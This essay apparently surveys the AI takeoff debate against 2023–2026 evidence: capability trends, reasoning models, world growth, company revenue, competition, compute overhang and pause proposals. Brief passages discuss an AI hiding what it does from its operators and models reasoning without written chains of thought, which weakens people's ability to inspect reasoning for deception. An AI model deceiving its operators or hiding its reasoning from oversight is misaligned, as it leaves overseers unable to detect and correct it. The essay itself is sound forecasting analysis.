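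The AI Security Institute found in May 2026 that the newest models also exceeded the earlier trend on its tests of autonomous hacking. Progress in one field can therefore speed up even when the average across fields stays on trend. The average also hides differences between leading models. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* lists separate versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. Astra scores 170 in mathematics and 164 in software engineering, where it trails Claude Fable 5.1.

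### Whether reasoning models were a jump

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first widely used reasoning models. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers, to train such models to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they reply. Are reasoning models the sort of breakthrough that people who expected jumps had in mind?

In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier results on four measures of ability and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. The curves included a straight line, an exponential and a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a definite date, as Solomonoff's equations do. On three of the measures, two straight lines predicted best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times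 as fast. Several accelerating curves did well too, so Epoch could not establish an exact rate of growth.

The fourth measure, based on a programming benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and companies have not focused their training on these conditions. But the measure had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to easily detect a change of pace. The three measures that did show acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and so provide the rewards that reinforcement learning needs.

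Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the frontier rose 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for others. On the day o1-preview appeared, the trend line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 and the line for other models at 132.6. The estimated jump of 4.7 points equals about nine months of progress at the older rate. When AI Impacts searched the history of technology, it recorded only jumps of more than ten years' progress, so the jump from reasoning models was small by that standard.

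The steeper trend has mattered far more than any single jump. By June 2026, Fable 5 had reached a score that the old trend would not have reached until about May 2029. The frontier had pulled almost three years ahead of that trend in 21 months, although no single release had added more than about a year's worth of progress at the old rate. A forecaster who expected continuity in 2023 and extrapolated the existing trend would have been right that there would be no leaps, but would have badly underestimated how far AI would advance.

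The size of the bend is uncertain because the older trend is a poor baseline. GPT-4 scored 126.2 in March 2023, and the best model eleven months later scored 126.5. The older trend's slow rate partly reflects this flat year, after which other companies caught up and progress resumed. The cause is also uncertain, since reasoning may have sustained an acceleration that something else began. *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* dates the start of the faster trend in horizons to February or March 2024, half a year before o1-preview, and several models without built-in reasoning are already on that trend. Epoch acknowledges that developers made several changes within a few months, including more reinforcement learning and more compute for each answer.

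The pace of progress can change even when total compute grows gradually, if companies change how they divide it. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of the training budget, a company can increase it almost a hundredfold without spending more in total. After that, it can grow only as fast as the budget. *METR Time Horizons* therefore argues that the recent growth in reinforcement learning compute, which it puts at about tenfold a year, will probably slow in 2026 or 2027. Reinforcement learning resembles a threshold insight on a small scale because it made a large amount of existing hardware more useful. But companies took many months to exploit it, and rivals released their own reasoning models within months.

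### The pace in 2026

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, reopened the question. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, which includes some internal benchmarks, and its models' scores had risen at a steady rate. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates from Anthropic's chart that Mythos scored about 8 points above Opus 4.6, which was two months older. At the earlier rate of about 15.5 points a year, that gain would have taken six months.

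The same data can give very different growth rates, depending on where the new trend is assumed to start. Progress became 1.86 times as fast if the trend starts at Opus 4.5, but 4.28 times as fast if it starts one release later, at Opus 4.6. Any short series that ends in a large step has this problem, and we need results from later models to tell whether the step began a steeper trend.

METR had some of those later results when it reported on Anthropic in November 2026, after eleven weeks inside the company. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, says they included three unreleased models whose training finished between July and October. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Globaia puts the rise at about 15 points a year before and 29 after. In *AI R&D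 Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi says he thinks the unreleased models rule out a reading that the public models alone would allow, in which scores jumped once, at Mythos, and rose at the same pace before and after.

When METR added other companies' models, the speed-up fell to 1.4. That lower figure might be more accurate if Anthropic had been behind in 2025 and was partly catching up, but it might be too low if competitors had tuned their earlier models more closely to the benchmarks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) relays two other cautions from METR, that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR was nevertheless confident that training compute had not started growing faster, so progress at Anthropic seems to have accelerated for other reasons. METR attributed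 most of the current speed-up to AI's help with research.

The change is less certain in published models. In September, Astra was within a point of Epoch's trend line. Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November, according to Globaia, which put it about five months ahead of the trend. The line was at 168 by then, and Epoch's 90% prediction interval ran from about 164 to 174. Epoch had rescaled the index in the meantime, lowering GPT-4 from 126 to 122, so the score is not strictly comparable with the forecast. One model at the edge of the interval is not enough to establish another bend in the trend.

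### Where smooth measures may mislead

On the gradualist reading of this record, scaling has produced the continuous progress that Christiano described. The largest steps in the broad measures equalled months of progress at the prevailing rate, or at most a little over a year. Investors and rival developers have usually seen a slightly worse model before each better one. Progress has still been fast, with 50% horizons rising in just over three years from about 30 seconds for the model behind the first ChatGPT to 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

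People who expect a sudden takeoff can accept all these figures. An AI's index score doesn't determine whether it can break into a network or deceive its operators, and the twenty-step table shows how a small gain in reliability can determine whether it succeeds. Yudkowsky's example of an AI that hides 95% of what it is doing, and later all of it, is another case of a small gain with a large effect. A forecaster could predict such thresholds only by measuring the relevant component of the ability beforehand, and standard benchmarks don't necessarily include it.

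The general indices can miss fast progress in a specific ability, such as solving problems without writing out any reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's time horizon without written reasoning is roughly 15 to 40 minutes. A few months earlier, using data up to April 2026, the same team had predicted that such horizons could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because Astra nearly saturated the tests, but it suggests that the model is around three years ahead of that forecast, even though it was almost exactly on Epoch's general trend. Faster progress in this ability matters in practice because written reasoning is one of the few things people can inspect for signs of deception.

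High scores can also exaggerate how close a threshold is. In a study in METR's *Notes*, roughly half of the AI-written software fixes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests would not have been accepted by the software's maintainers. METR also found that AI systems do worse on messy tasks, and worse still when people judge the whole result. Practical ability may therefore lag behind the indices for some time, then catch up quickly once models can meet the standards that the tests leave out.

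The measurements also end before the range that matters most to the argument about takeoff. METR warns that horizons above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and Mythos Preview had already reached about that level in April 2026. If horizons keep doubling every four months, they will grow from 16 hours to 160 hours, a working month, in a little over 13 months. To measure horizons that long properly, METR would need people to attempt month-long tasks. One attempt at each of a hundred such tasks would take 16,000 hours, or about eight years of full-time work for one person.

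## 2023–2026: the economy and competition compared with the gradual forecasts

Scaling has improved AI fairly steadily, but Christiano and Hanson also made forecasts about the economy and competition. Christiano expected weaker AI to transform the economy before very powerful AI existed. Hanson expected many firms to share in rapid growth, with none far ahead. By late 2026 the leading AI companies were earning tens of billions of dollars a year and frequently overtaking each other, but world output was still growing at about its usual rate.

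### World output

Christiano's test requires world output to double in four years, which would take growth of about 19% a year. The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast growth of 3.1% for 2026 and 3.4% for 2027, after 3.5% in 2025. At 3.1% a year, output takes about 23 years to double.

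AI already affects these figures, mainly through companies' spending on it. The IMF thought this investment was offsetting the energy shock from the war in the Middle East, which had kept oil above $100 a barrel. Countries that supply hardware, such as South Korea and Malaysia, received some of the largest forecast upgrades. The United States gains less from the boom than its spending suggests because it imports so much of the equipment, which counts toward the output of the places that make it, such as Taiwan.

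Christiano argued that AI would raise output by doing useful work, whereas building a data centre raises output even if nobody ever finds a use for it. The IMF wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether the surge in demand would lead to faster productivity growth, according to Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026). In January, the IMF had estimated that AI might add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to world growth in the medium term, as The Korea Herald's *IMF sees steady global growth as AI boom offsets trade headwinds* (2026) reported. Adding the top of that range to the 2027 forecast gives growth of 4.2% a year, which would double output in about 17 years.

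The war makes a small effect of AI on world growth hard to detect. An IMF official said that growth in 2026 would have fallen to 2.5% if countries and companies had not drawn down oil reserves and found other suppliers. Those measures made a difference of 0.6 points, twice the most that the IMF had expected AI to add that year. A gain as large as Christiano's test requires would still be visible.

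### Revenue and profit

AI companies' revenue supports the gradual forecast much more strongly. Anthropic's revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports $33.2 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 13 times as much as a year earlier.

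OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. The main figure in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) comes from an unnamed person. The later figures also come from unnamed sources, in a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
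| Revenue, July to September 2026 | $17.0 billion (company filing) | $10 billion (unnamed source) |
| Growth over the previous quarter | 47% | Nearly 50% |
| Operating loss in the quarter | $0.6 billion (company filing) | $10.9 billion (press report) |
| Latest annualised revenue | $81 billion, end of October (company's own measure) | $50 billion, end of November (unnamed sources) |

Before a company lists its shares, US rules require auditors to check its annual accounts but not its quarterly results. Annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, is not a standard accounting measure. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI regains momentum with record $10b quarter*, OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of September, although another report had put it at $70 billion. The two companies have also calculated revenue differently, so the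 columns of the table are not strictly comparable.

Even so, revenue has grown much faster than Christiano suggested for OpenAI's Codex in 2021, when he and Yudkowsky were trying to agree on a bet. A product that earned $10 million that year and doubled its revenue annually would earn $320 million in 2026. Anthropic, which sells much of its AI for writing code, took in that much every two days in the third quarter.

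The two companies' latest annualised revenues add up to $131 billion, or roughly a tenth of one percent of world output. World output would have to rise by about $20 trillion, around 150 times that amount, to grow by 19% in a year. Revenue is only a rough guide to AI's contribution, because customers may gain far more than they pay, or may have moved spending from other software.

Christiano also expected developers to make enormous profits from AI that came before the most powerful systems. So far, investors have given developers enormous sums, and the developers have spent most of it. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and then returned to making a loss, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026). The expectation of profit has been enough to keep investors funding developers. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, it raised $81 billion,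 the most any company had ever raised in a listing.

### Adoption and productivity

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks a large sample of businesses whether they have used AI in the last two weeks. The share that said yes rose from 17.3% in early November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the official data by the consultancy Kent Applied. Over almost the same period, the best score on the hardest tier of FrontierMath rose from below 10% to nearly 98%. If adoption keeps rising at the same pace, half of US businesses will be using AI in about three years.

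Longer comparisons are unreliable because the bureau keeps changing the question. It used to ask about AI in "producing goods or services", but since November 2025 it has asked about any business function. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) plotted the answers by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"*. About 12% of firms with at least 250 employees reported using AI in September 2025 and about 30% in February 2026, but much of that rise probably came from the broader question. By October 2026 the figure was 40.7%, compared with 23.3% for firms with one to four employees. The bureau has since replaced "AI" in the question with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, so the next figures may not be comparable either.

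Firms that use AI often use it little. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, or about half a percent a year. The researchers first published these results in February 2026, so they are weak evidence about the effects of models released since.

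A later Goldman Sachs survey, carried out in August 2026, found a similar gap between trying AI and reorganising work around it. The Tribune's *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc* (2026) reports that 86% of the small-business owners surveyed used AI, but only 15% had fully integrated it into their main operations. Of those who used it, 93% thought it had helped their business, and 84% had not changed the size of their workforce because of it. All 2,473 owners had been through the bank's training programme, so they are probably keener on new methods than most small-business owners.

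### How capability can outrun the economy

Suppose that firms employing a quarter of all workers use AI for tasks that take up 5% of those workers' time, and that AI halves the time those tasks take. This frees about 0.6% of the economy's working time. A perfect AI that finished the same tasks instantly would free 1.25%. To gain more than that, firms have to use AI for more of their work, which means finding suitable tasks, training staff, checking results and sometimes getting a regulator's permission. A better model makes some of these steps easier, but firms still have to carry them out.

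Christiano's argument depends on people having time to put one AI to use before a better one arrives. A few months is enough for investors, and AI companies' revenue has responded almost as quickly. But a bank or a hospital may take years to change how it works, and by then developers will have released several better models. So a slightly worse AI can come first, as Christiano expected, and still have much less economic effect than its successor.

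Christiano's test for a slow takeoff may therefore fail even if AI improves without any jumps. If output grows by 3.4% in 2027, as the IMF forecasts, it must then grow by about 25% a year for three years to double over the four years to the end of 2030. If 2028 is also an ordinary year, growth must average 37% in 2029 and 2030. Anyone who expects superintelligence by about 2029, and an economy that doubles within a year soon afterwards, should therefore expect a fast takeoff by his definition.

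However, the test could still pass if AI spreads slowly. If the obstacles that hold AI back now also hold back a superintelligence, because factories still take years to build and courts and regulators still work at human speed, growth may rise gradually long after AI has become very powerful. Output could then double over four years before it doubles in one, as the test requires. The test fails only if very powerful AI gets round these obstacles much faster than today's AI does. Yudkowsky expected it to, while Christiano expected people to remove many of the obstacles earlier because doing so would be so profitable. The record so far favours Yudkowsky's view that weaker AI would have little effect on world output, but it can't show what a much stronger AI would do.

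### How long the lead lasts

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, stayed at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year, far longer than any later model. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times between February 2024, when Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and the summer of 2026. The longest lead in that time was o1's, at just over three months, and the median was about seven weeks.

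These figures are for models, so they include changes of lead between two models from the same company. A company may lead for longer than seven weeks, but the margins have been small. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 became the first Anthropic model to lead since 2024. It scored 161 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 160, according to ProPakistani. That one-point gap is less than a month's progress at the recent rate.

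Customers seem willing to switch too. By some measures Anthropic overtook OpenAI in 2026 by selling tools for coding and office work. OpenAI's sales surged after it released GPT-6 in September, then stalled. The Wall Street Journal's sources largely blamed the stall on a weak successor, GPT-6.2. OpenAI has also cut its prices aggressively, which fits Hanson's prediction that competition would push prices towards running costs but doesn't confirm it. The companies' losses don't show that prices are near running costs either, since a company can earn a good margin on each answer and still lose money by training the next model.

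GPT-4's lead lasted about as long as Hanson thought the leader in brain emulation could stay ahead, and every later lead has been shorter. He expected short leads because knowledge leaks and there are few different methods, and both reasons seem to hold for language models. The single dominant project that Yudkowsky expected has not appeared. This counts only moderately against him, because he expected it to pull ahead once an AI could do most of the work of improving itself. But he also thought that a few private insights might put one project far ahead, and so far none has done so for long.

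Hanson also forecast an economy that doubles in months. That growth has not begun, so the record supports his forecast about rivalry but does not yet test the one about growth.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run and modify the models. This spreads AI more widely than renting it out, and a developer can't take a published model back. These open-weight models generally trail the best closed ones, and the same delay leaves them further behind in capability when progress is faster. If the frontier rises 14 points a year on Epoch's index, a model six months behind trails by 7 points. At 29 points a year, the recent rate that Globaia gives for Anthropic's models, it trails by more than 14 points.

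### A contest among very few companies

Very few companies can compete at the frontier of AI, whereas Hanson imagined dozens of groups racing to emulate a brain. Anthropic has committed to spending $900.9 billion, almost all of it on computing and infrastructure, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion falls due in the year to September 2027, while some of the rest is spread over almost two decades. OpenAI has reportedly committed to about $750 billion by 2030. Christiano expected vast spending to leave few easy gains at the frontier, but such spending also keeps most newcomers out.

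The companies that do compete partly depend on each other. Anthropic warned investors that it competes for computing power with much richer technology companies, many of which develop rival models. Some of these competitors also back it. Google and Microsoft, along with the chip companies Nvidia and Broadcom, are among the partners that agreed to buy $26 billion of its shares alongside the public sale. Most of the world's advanced chip-making is in Taiwan, chiefly at one company, TSMC. Several developers might therefore stay level for years and all stop at once if that supply failed.

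Developers also withhold some of what they have built. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to partners in its Project Glasswing programme before the public could use it, and they used it to find and fix security flaws. Epoch AI reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Other causes may have contributed, but the timing suggests that a few months' access to a restricted model can be very valuable. In November, Anthropic released two variants of the same model, Claude Fable 5.2 for general use and Claude Mythos 5.2 for vetted organisations working in fields such as cybersecurity.

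Anthropic rents out most of what its model can do and lets selected customers use the rest, which is closer to Hanson's expectation than to Shulman's. But public rankings leave out unreleased models, and METR examined three of those at Anthropic. A company might look level with its rivals while its own researchers use a better model. If Shulman was right about the value of keeping the best system in-house, the gap between what companies use and what they sell should widen as AI does more of their research.

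## 2020–2026: whether scaling leaves spare hardware for a sudden jump

The number of copies an AI company can run matters if it keeps its best model for its own research. Scaling looks like Shulman and Sandberg's gentle case, in which only a few copies can run at first, because developers have wanted about as many chips as they could get. Yet people warn of an overhang, and they use the word for at least four different reserves.

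| What is in reserve | What would release it | Does it need a new method? |
|---|---|---|
| The chips that trained a model | Using them to run copies | No |
| Money that companies have not yet spent on AI | A decision to pay for a much larger training run | No |
| Chips and ideas that accumulate during a pause | The end of the pause | No |
| Data centres full of today's models | A far more efficient algorithm | Yes |

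### Training costs more than running

In a comment on Andy Jones's *Are we in an AI overhang?* (2020), the pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out that GPT-3 cost millions of dollars to train but pennies to run. He called this the "neural net overhang", because anyone with enough hardware to train a powerful network already has enough to run many copies of it.

A rule of thumb from Kaplan and colleagues' work on scaling laws shows how many. To process one token, a network with *N* parameters performs about 2*N* operations, one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. In training, the computer must also work backwards through the network to find out how each parameter should change, which takes about 4*N* more. Training on *D* tokens therefore takes about 6*ND* operations, and the same compute could later generate

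6*ND* ÷ 2*N* = 3*D* tokens

The size of the network cancels out, so the answer depends only on how much text the model learned from.

Suppose a developer trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in three months. Over the next three months, the same chips could generate 45 trillion tokens. If a person at work thinks at about four tokens a second for 2,000 hours a year, that is 28.8 million tokens a year, so 45 trillion tokens equal 1.56 million worker-years. For those three months, the developer would have the equivalent of 6.25 million extra workers.

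Several factors reduce this figure. A reasoning model may write many tokens for each one a person would need. Generating text also uses chips less efficiently than training does, because the chip must fetch the model's parameters from memory for each new token and store the text so far. Serving many users at once lets them share each fetch, but long texts soon fill the memory. Customers will also be using most of the company's chips. The reductions below are illustrative.

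| Assumption added | Equivalent workforce |
|---|---|
| None | 6,250,000 |
| The model writes 20 tokens where a person thinks one | 312,500 |
| Chips work at a fifth of their training efficiency | 62,500 |
| Customers use four-fifths of the chips | 12,500 |

Together, these assumptions cut the workforce 500-fold, to 12,500 copies. These would probably still outnumber the research staff of any AI company, though how much they would speed up research is a separate question.

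Developers have had this kind of hardware reserve since GPT-3, and it has not yet caused a jump. When a company finishes a new model, many of its chips are already running the old one. If the old model does the same work slightly less well, switching those chips to the new model increases the amount of useful work only slightly. The amount jumps only if the old model was nearly useless at the job, as can happen when a job has many steps and one mistake ruins it.

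One reader found the high cost of training reassuring because it would keep a network from quickly retraining itself. Gwern answered that GPT-3 could pick up new tasks from a few examples, without retraining, and that developers can often compress a network to as little as a hundredth of its size. Both were right, because owners can copy and adapt a model quickly, but making a much better one has usually taken another large training run.

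### Companies could suddenly spend more

In his essay, Jones estimated that GPT-3 cost $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labour. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and another $20 billion on buildings and equipment. A hundred times GPT-3's compute would have cost any of them about $500 million, and Jones feared that GPT-3 would lead them to spend that much within months.

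That did not happen. Nine months later Jones called his post "shrill" and wrote that convincing the people with the budgets was apparently much harder than he had thought. Gwern attributed this to Google's two AI laboratories not believing in scaling as OpenAI did, though both moved a long way towards it over the next two years. Chips were also scarce. By Jones's figures, GPT-3 needed about 1% of Nvidia's quarterly data-centre sales, so one model with a hundred times the compute would have needed a whole quarter's sales.

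The hundredfold increase took about three years instead. *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), by the AI safety group Redwood Research, cites Epoch AI's finding that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing 4.5-fold a year, which gives a hundredfold increase in 3.1 years. Redwood counted xAI's Grok 3, released in February 2025, as roughly on this trend. If GPT-3 was also on the trend, Grok 3 used more than a thousand times as much compute as GPT-3. Redwood expected growth to slow to perhaps 3.5-fold a year, partly because companies would not keep lengthening their training runs.

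Much of the money Jones saw in reserve has since gone into data centres. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, up from $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). Another hundredfold increase in this spending would cost more than half of the world's annual output. A company could still make a smaller jump by moving chips from other work to one training run. If its largest run normally uses a tenth of its compute, it could make the next one ten times as large without buying more chips.

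Electricity has also become a constraint on training, though Jones did not include it among his possible constraints. He estimated that GPT-3 took about 500 chip-years to train. At 300 watts a chip, doing that in a month would draw about 2 megawatts. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking lists the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, with a capacity of about 946 megawatts. Power stations and chip factories take years to build, so a sudden increase in spending would at first mostly raise prices.

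If the supply of compute grows more slowly, progress should slow too. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose roughly linearly with training compute. In the paper's model, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons, so a horizon that doubles every four months would double every eight. With companies' current approach to scaling, running out of spare money and power is a reason to expect slower progress.

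### A pause could store up progress

In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, written for OpenAI in February 2023, Altman argued for building AGI soon, before a large overhang of spare compute built up. He thought this would probably make takeoff slower, giving people more time to solve safety problems and adapt. OpenAI still expected a transition that started slowly to go "pretty quickly in the final stages".

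A year later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Altman was trying to raise up to $7 trillion to make more AI chips. In Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy*, the journalist Garrison Lovely thought this was hard to reconcile with the earlier argument, since more chips would increase the overhang Altman claimed to worry about. Even 1% of the sum would have nearly doubled the world's annual spending on chipmaking equipment. In a later comment on his article, Lovely noted that OpenAI had secured up to $1.5 trillion in compute deals in 2025, although later reports put its commitments up to 2030 at about half that.

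One of Altman's defenders in the comments argued that a growing supply of chips is safe if developers use each one immediately and learn from the results, because then no chips sit idle. This is a fair answer for scaling. But if somebody finds a much better algorithm, owners can switch chips already in use to it within days, so building more chips makes that kind of jump larger.

Altman's argument also applies to proposals for a pause. Heninger considers a five-year ban on progress in AI capabilities during which hardware keeps improving. How far AI could jump when the ban ends depends on what else continues during it. The table gives the possible jump in effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods. The assumptions are that the price of computing halves every two years, that better methods triple efficiency each year, and that the largest training runs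 would grow 4.5-fold a year without a ban.

| What continues during a five-year ban | Increase available when it ends |
|---|---|
| Chips get cheaper | About 6-fold |
| Chips get cheaper and methods improve | About 1,400-fold |
| Methods improve and companies keep expanding their data centres | About 450,000-fold, as much as without the ban |

A pause of two weeks would store up only about 6% more compute, even if data centres kept growing at the full rate.

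*Against "argument from overhang risk"* assumes that hardware progress depends on demand from AI developers, so a pause on training larger models would slow it. A critic replied that Nvidia grew by selling graphics cards for video games, and that demand for running existing models would keep rising. Games now make up a much smaller share of Nvidia's sales, but the point about running models has become stronger as companies sell more AI.

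Methods might improve less than the table assumes, because much research depends on large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) examined an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed important innovations from small models one at a time, they could account for less than a tenfold gain. Using other papers, they estimated that innovations they had not tested added less than another tenfold. According to *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a summary by the researchers' own group, MIT FutureTech, most of the gains came from innovations that save more compute at larger scales. A ban on large training runs would delay both the discovery of such methods and much of their benefit.

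Other estimates suggest a larger reserve. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that the training compute needed to match an earlier level of ability fell 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Some of that decline may depend on continued progress at the frontier, since developers who are catching up can learn from the outputs of better models. During a ban, they would have no new frontier models to learn from.

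Even a large reserve doesn't guarantee a rapid catch-up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* asks whether a company that resumes larger training runs would return to its old rate of growth or to the level it would otherwise have reached. Heninger looked at other technologies and found no clear precedent for such a catch-up, though he later noted that land speed records had partly caught up for a time and that the US navy between the world wars might be a similar case. A reader on AI Impacts' blog objected that most technologies are held back by research on the technology itself, which stops during a pause, whereas AI may be held back by compute, which keeps getting cheaper. That difference makes Heninger's history a weak guide to AI.

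A comment on *AI pause will likely backfire* suggests that progress would partly catch up after a pause. If a two-year pause were followed by a catch-up that recovered one year, powerful AI would still arrive a year late. People would have an extra year to prepare, but less time with each new model after the pause. *Against "argument from overhang risk"* argues that people often confuse this smaller benefit with harm. Overhang makes a pause harmful only if the faster progress afterward reduces safety by more than the delay improves it.

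*An AI slowdown is better than a pause* (2026) tries to avoid the sudden jump that could follow the end of a pause. It proposes slowing AI so that the amount of progress made in 2025 would take five to ten years, and keeping that pace until superintelligence exists, so nobody would have to choose a date for lifting a ban. But unused computing capacity would still build up. If companies could increase their largest training runs 3.5-fold a year and the rules allowed one such increase every five years, then after five years they could train with about 150 times (3.5⁴) the compute the rules allowed. The plan doesn't call for releasing this reserve, but it could still be released suddenly if a government abandoned the rules or somebody broke them. Limiting chip production as well as training would keep the reserve smaller.

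### A far more efficient algorithm could arrive

The reserves described so far could all exist with today's methods. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a jump from a new method instead. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he argues that language models will never reach superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually discover a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that these models lack.

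Byrnes bases his argument on the human brain. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, which he thinks all run much the same learning algorithm. The whole brain's design has to fit in a small genome, and people invented farming, computers and rockets without any change to that design. Byrnes infers that a similar algorithm could be trained to human level, and run there, on about one gaming graphics card. He estimates that training it would take less than a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022. If the largest training runs have since grown 3.5- to 4.5-fold a year, those of 2026 use 150,000 to 400,000 times as much compute as his system would need.

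Byrnes thinks that once the new method does anything impressive, superintelligence will take another 0 to 30 person-years of research. Thirty person-years is fifteen people working for two years, which is also his upper limit for how long this would take. At the lower end, a single training run might go from the first impressive results to superintelligence within a week. In Bostrom's terms, recalcitrance would be so low that takeoff would be fast without any increase in effort. Byrnes's case for a fast takeoff therefore doesn't depend on recursive self-improvement, which he thinks would only shorten an already short period. He expects takeoff to happen in a world much like today's, and guesses that it is probably 5 to 25 years away.

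This is the old link between insight and a fast takeoff, but with much more spare hardware. Smooth progress in language models can't refute it, because the forecast applies only if another method takes over. Byrnes also answers Grace's objection that developers would exploit every easy gain before human level. He points out that a smooth takeoff requires an obstacle that lets a system become impressive but keeps it short of superintelligence through hundreds of person-years of work, and he can't think of one. If researchers did get stuck, he expects they would find the missing details in 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

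Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested such an obstacle in the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects the first version of a brain-like algorithm to be perhaps a thousand times less efficient than the brain, and to work first in a huge data centre. Long before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a much larger computer should have a system that does much of AI research. Developers could also combine an early version with language models, or train it on human writing, to get useful results sooner. He adds that a simple core may still take a long time to develop. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the essentials of modern language models, even though they took many years of research.

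Byrnes replied that an unfinished version would look unimpressive because language models would already do everything it could do. One commenter argued that evolution must have built the brain from parts that were useful separately. Another answered that someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may get nothing to work until the last piece is in place, even though engineers originally developed the engine in steps. This resembles Bostrom's case in which a final undetected error holds up brain emulation. The steam engine argument explains why a working version could arrive suddenly, but doesn't show that the first one would be close to superintelligence.

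The record of efficiency gains partly supports Greenblatt. In Gundlach and colleagues' tests, the innovations that worked on small models contributed little, and most of the gains came with scale. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, shows the same pattern. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the model's final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, but that its most effective innovations work best at scale. In a note added to his essay in July 2026, Byrnes argues that such gains reflect language models' reliance on data and compute, which a brain-like system would not share. That may be true, but his estimate would still rest on his understanding of the brain, with no working system to support it.

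Existing data centres might also be poorly suited to a new method. A chip designer who commented on Lovely's article pointed out that AI chips and the connections between them are increasingly specialised for transformers. This could mean a company could immediately run fewer copies, though it would matter little if each copy needed only one ordinary graphics card.

Greenblatt gave about a 3% chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks, before any better-equipped group built powerful AI. He gave about a 10% chance of a milder jump, worth at least two years of ordinary progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. He equated two years of progress with roughly a 400-fold increase in effective compute, so an algorithm a thousand times as efficient would be worth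 about 2.3 years. That would be a small jump by AI Impacts' standard, but it would still surprise everyone.

He also counted the enormous investment in AI as evidence favoring a gradual takeoff by a factor of about two. That would lower a 50% probability for a scenario like Byrnes's to about 33%.

### Ability that costs compute every time

Reasoning models are a reason to expect a slower takeoff. Training is done once for all copies, but a model that has to think at length uses extra compute on every task. If the first model that can do a researcher's job needs 2,000 tokens for each token of human thought, instead of the 20 assumed earlier, the workforce shrinks from 12,500 to 125. People would then see expensive demonstrations of an ability before companies could use it widely, much as Miller expected the first em to be slow and expensive.

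A commenter on Lovely's article gave a similar example in dollars. If each running copy of a human-level AI needs $3.2 million of hardware, a data centre with $10 billion of chips can run about 3,100 copies. He based the $3.2 million on a guess that GPT-4 runs on 128 H100 chips, and noted that those chips serve several conversations at once, so the number of copies could be several times higher.

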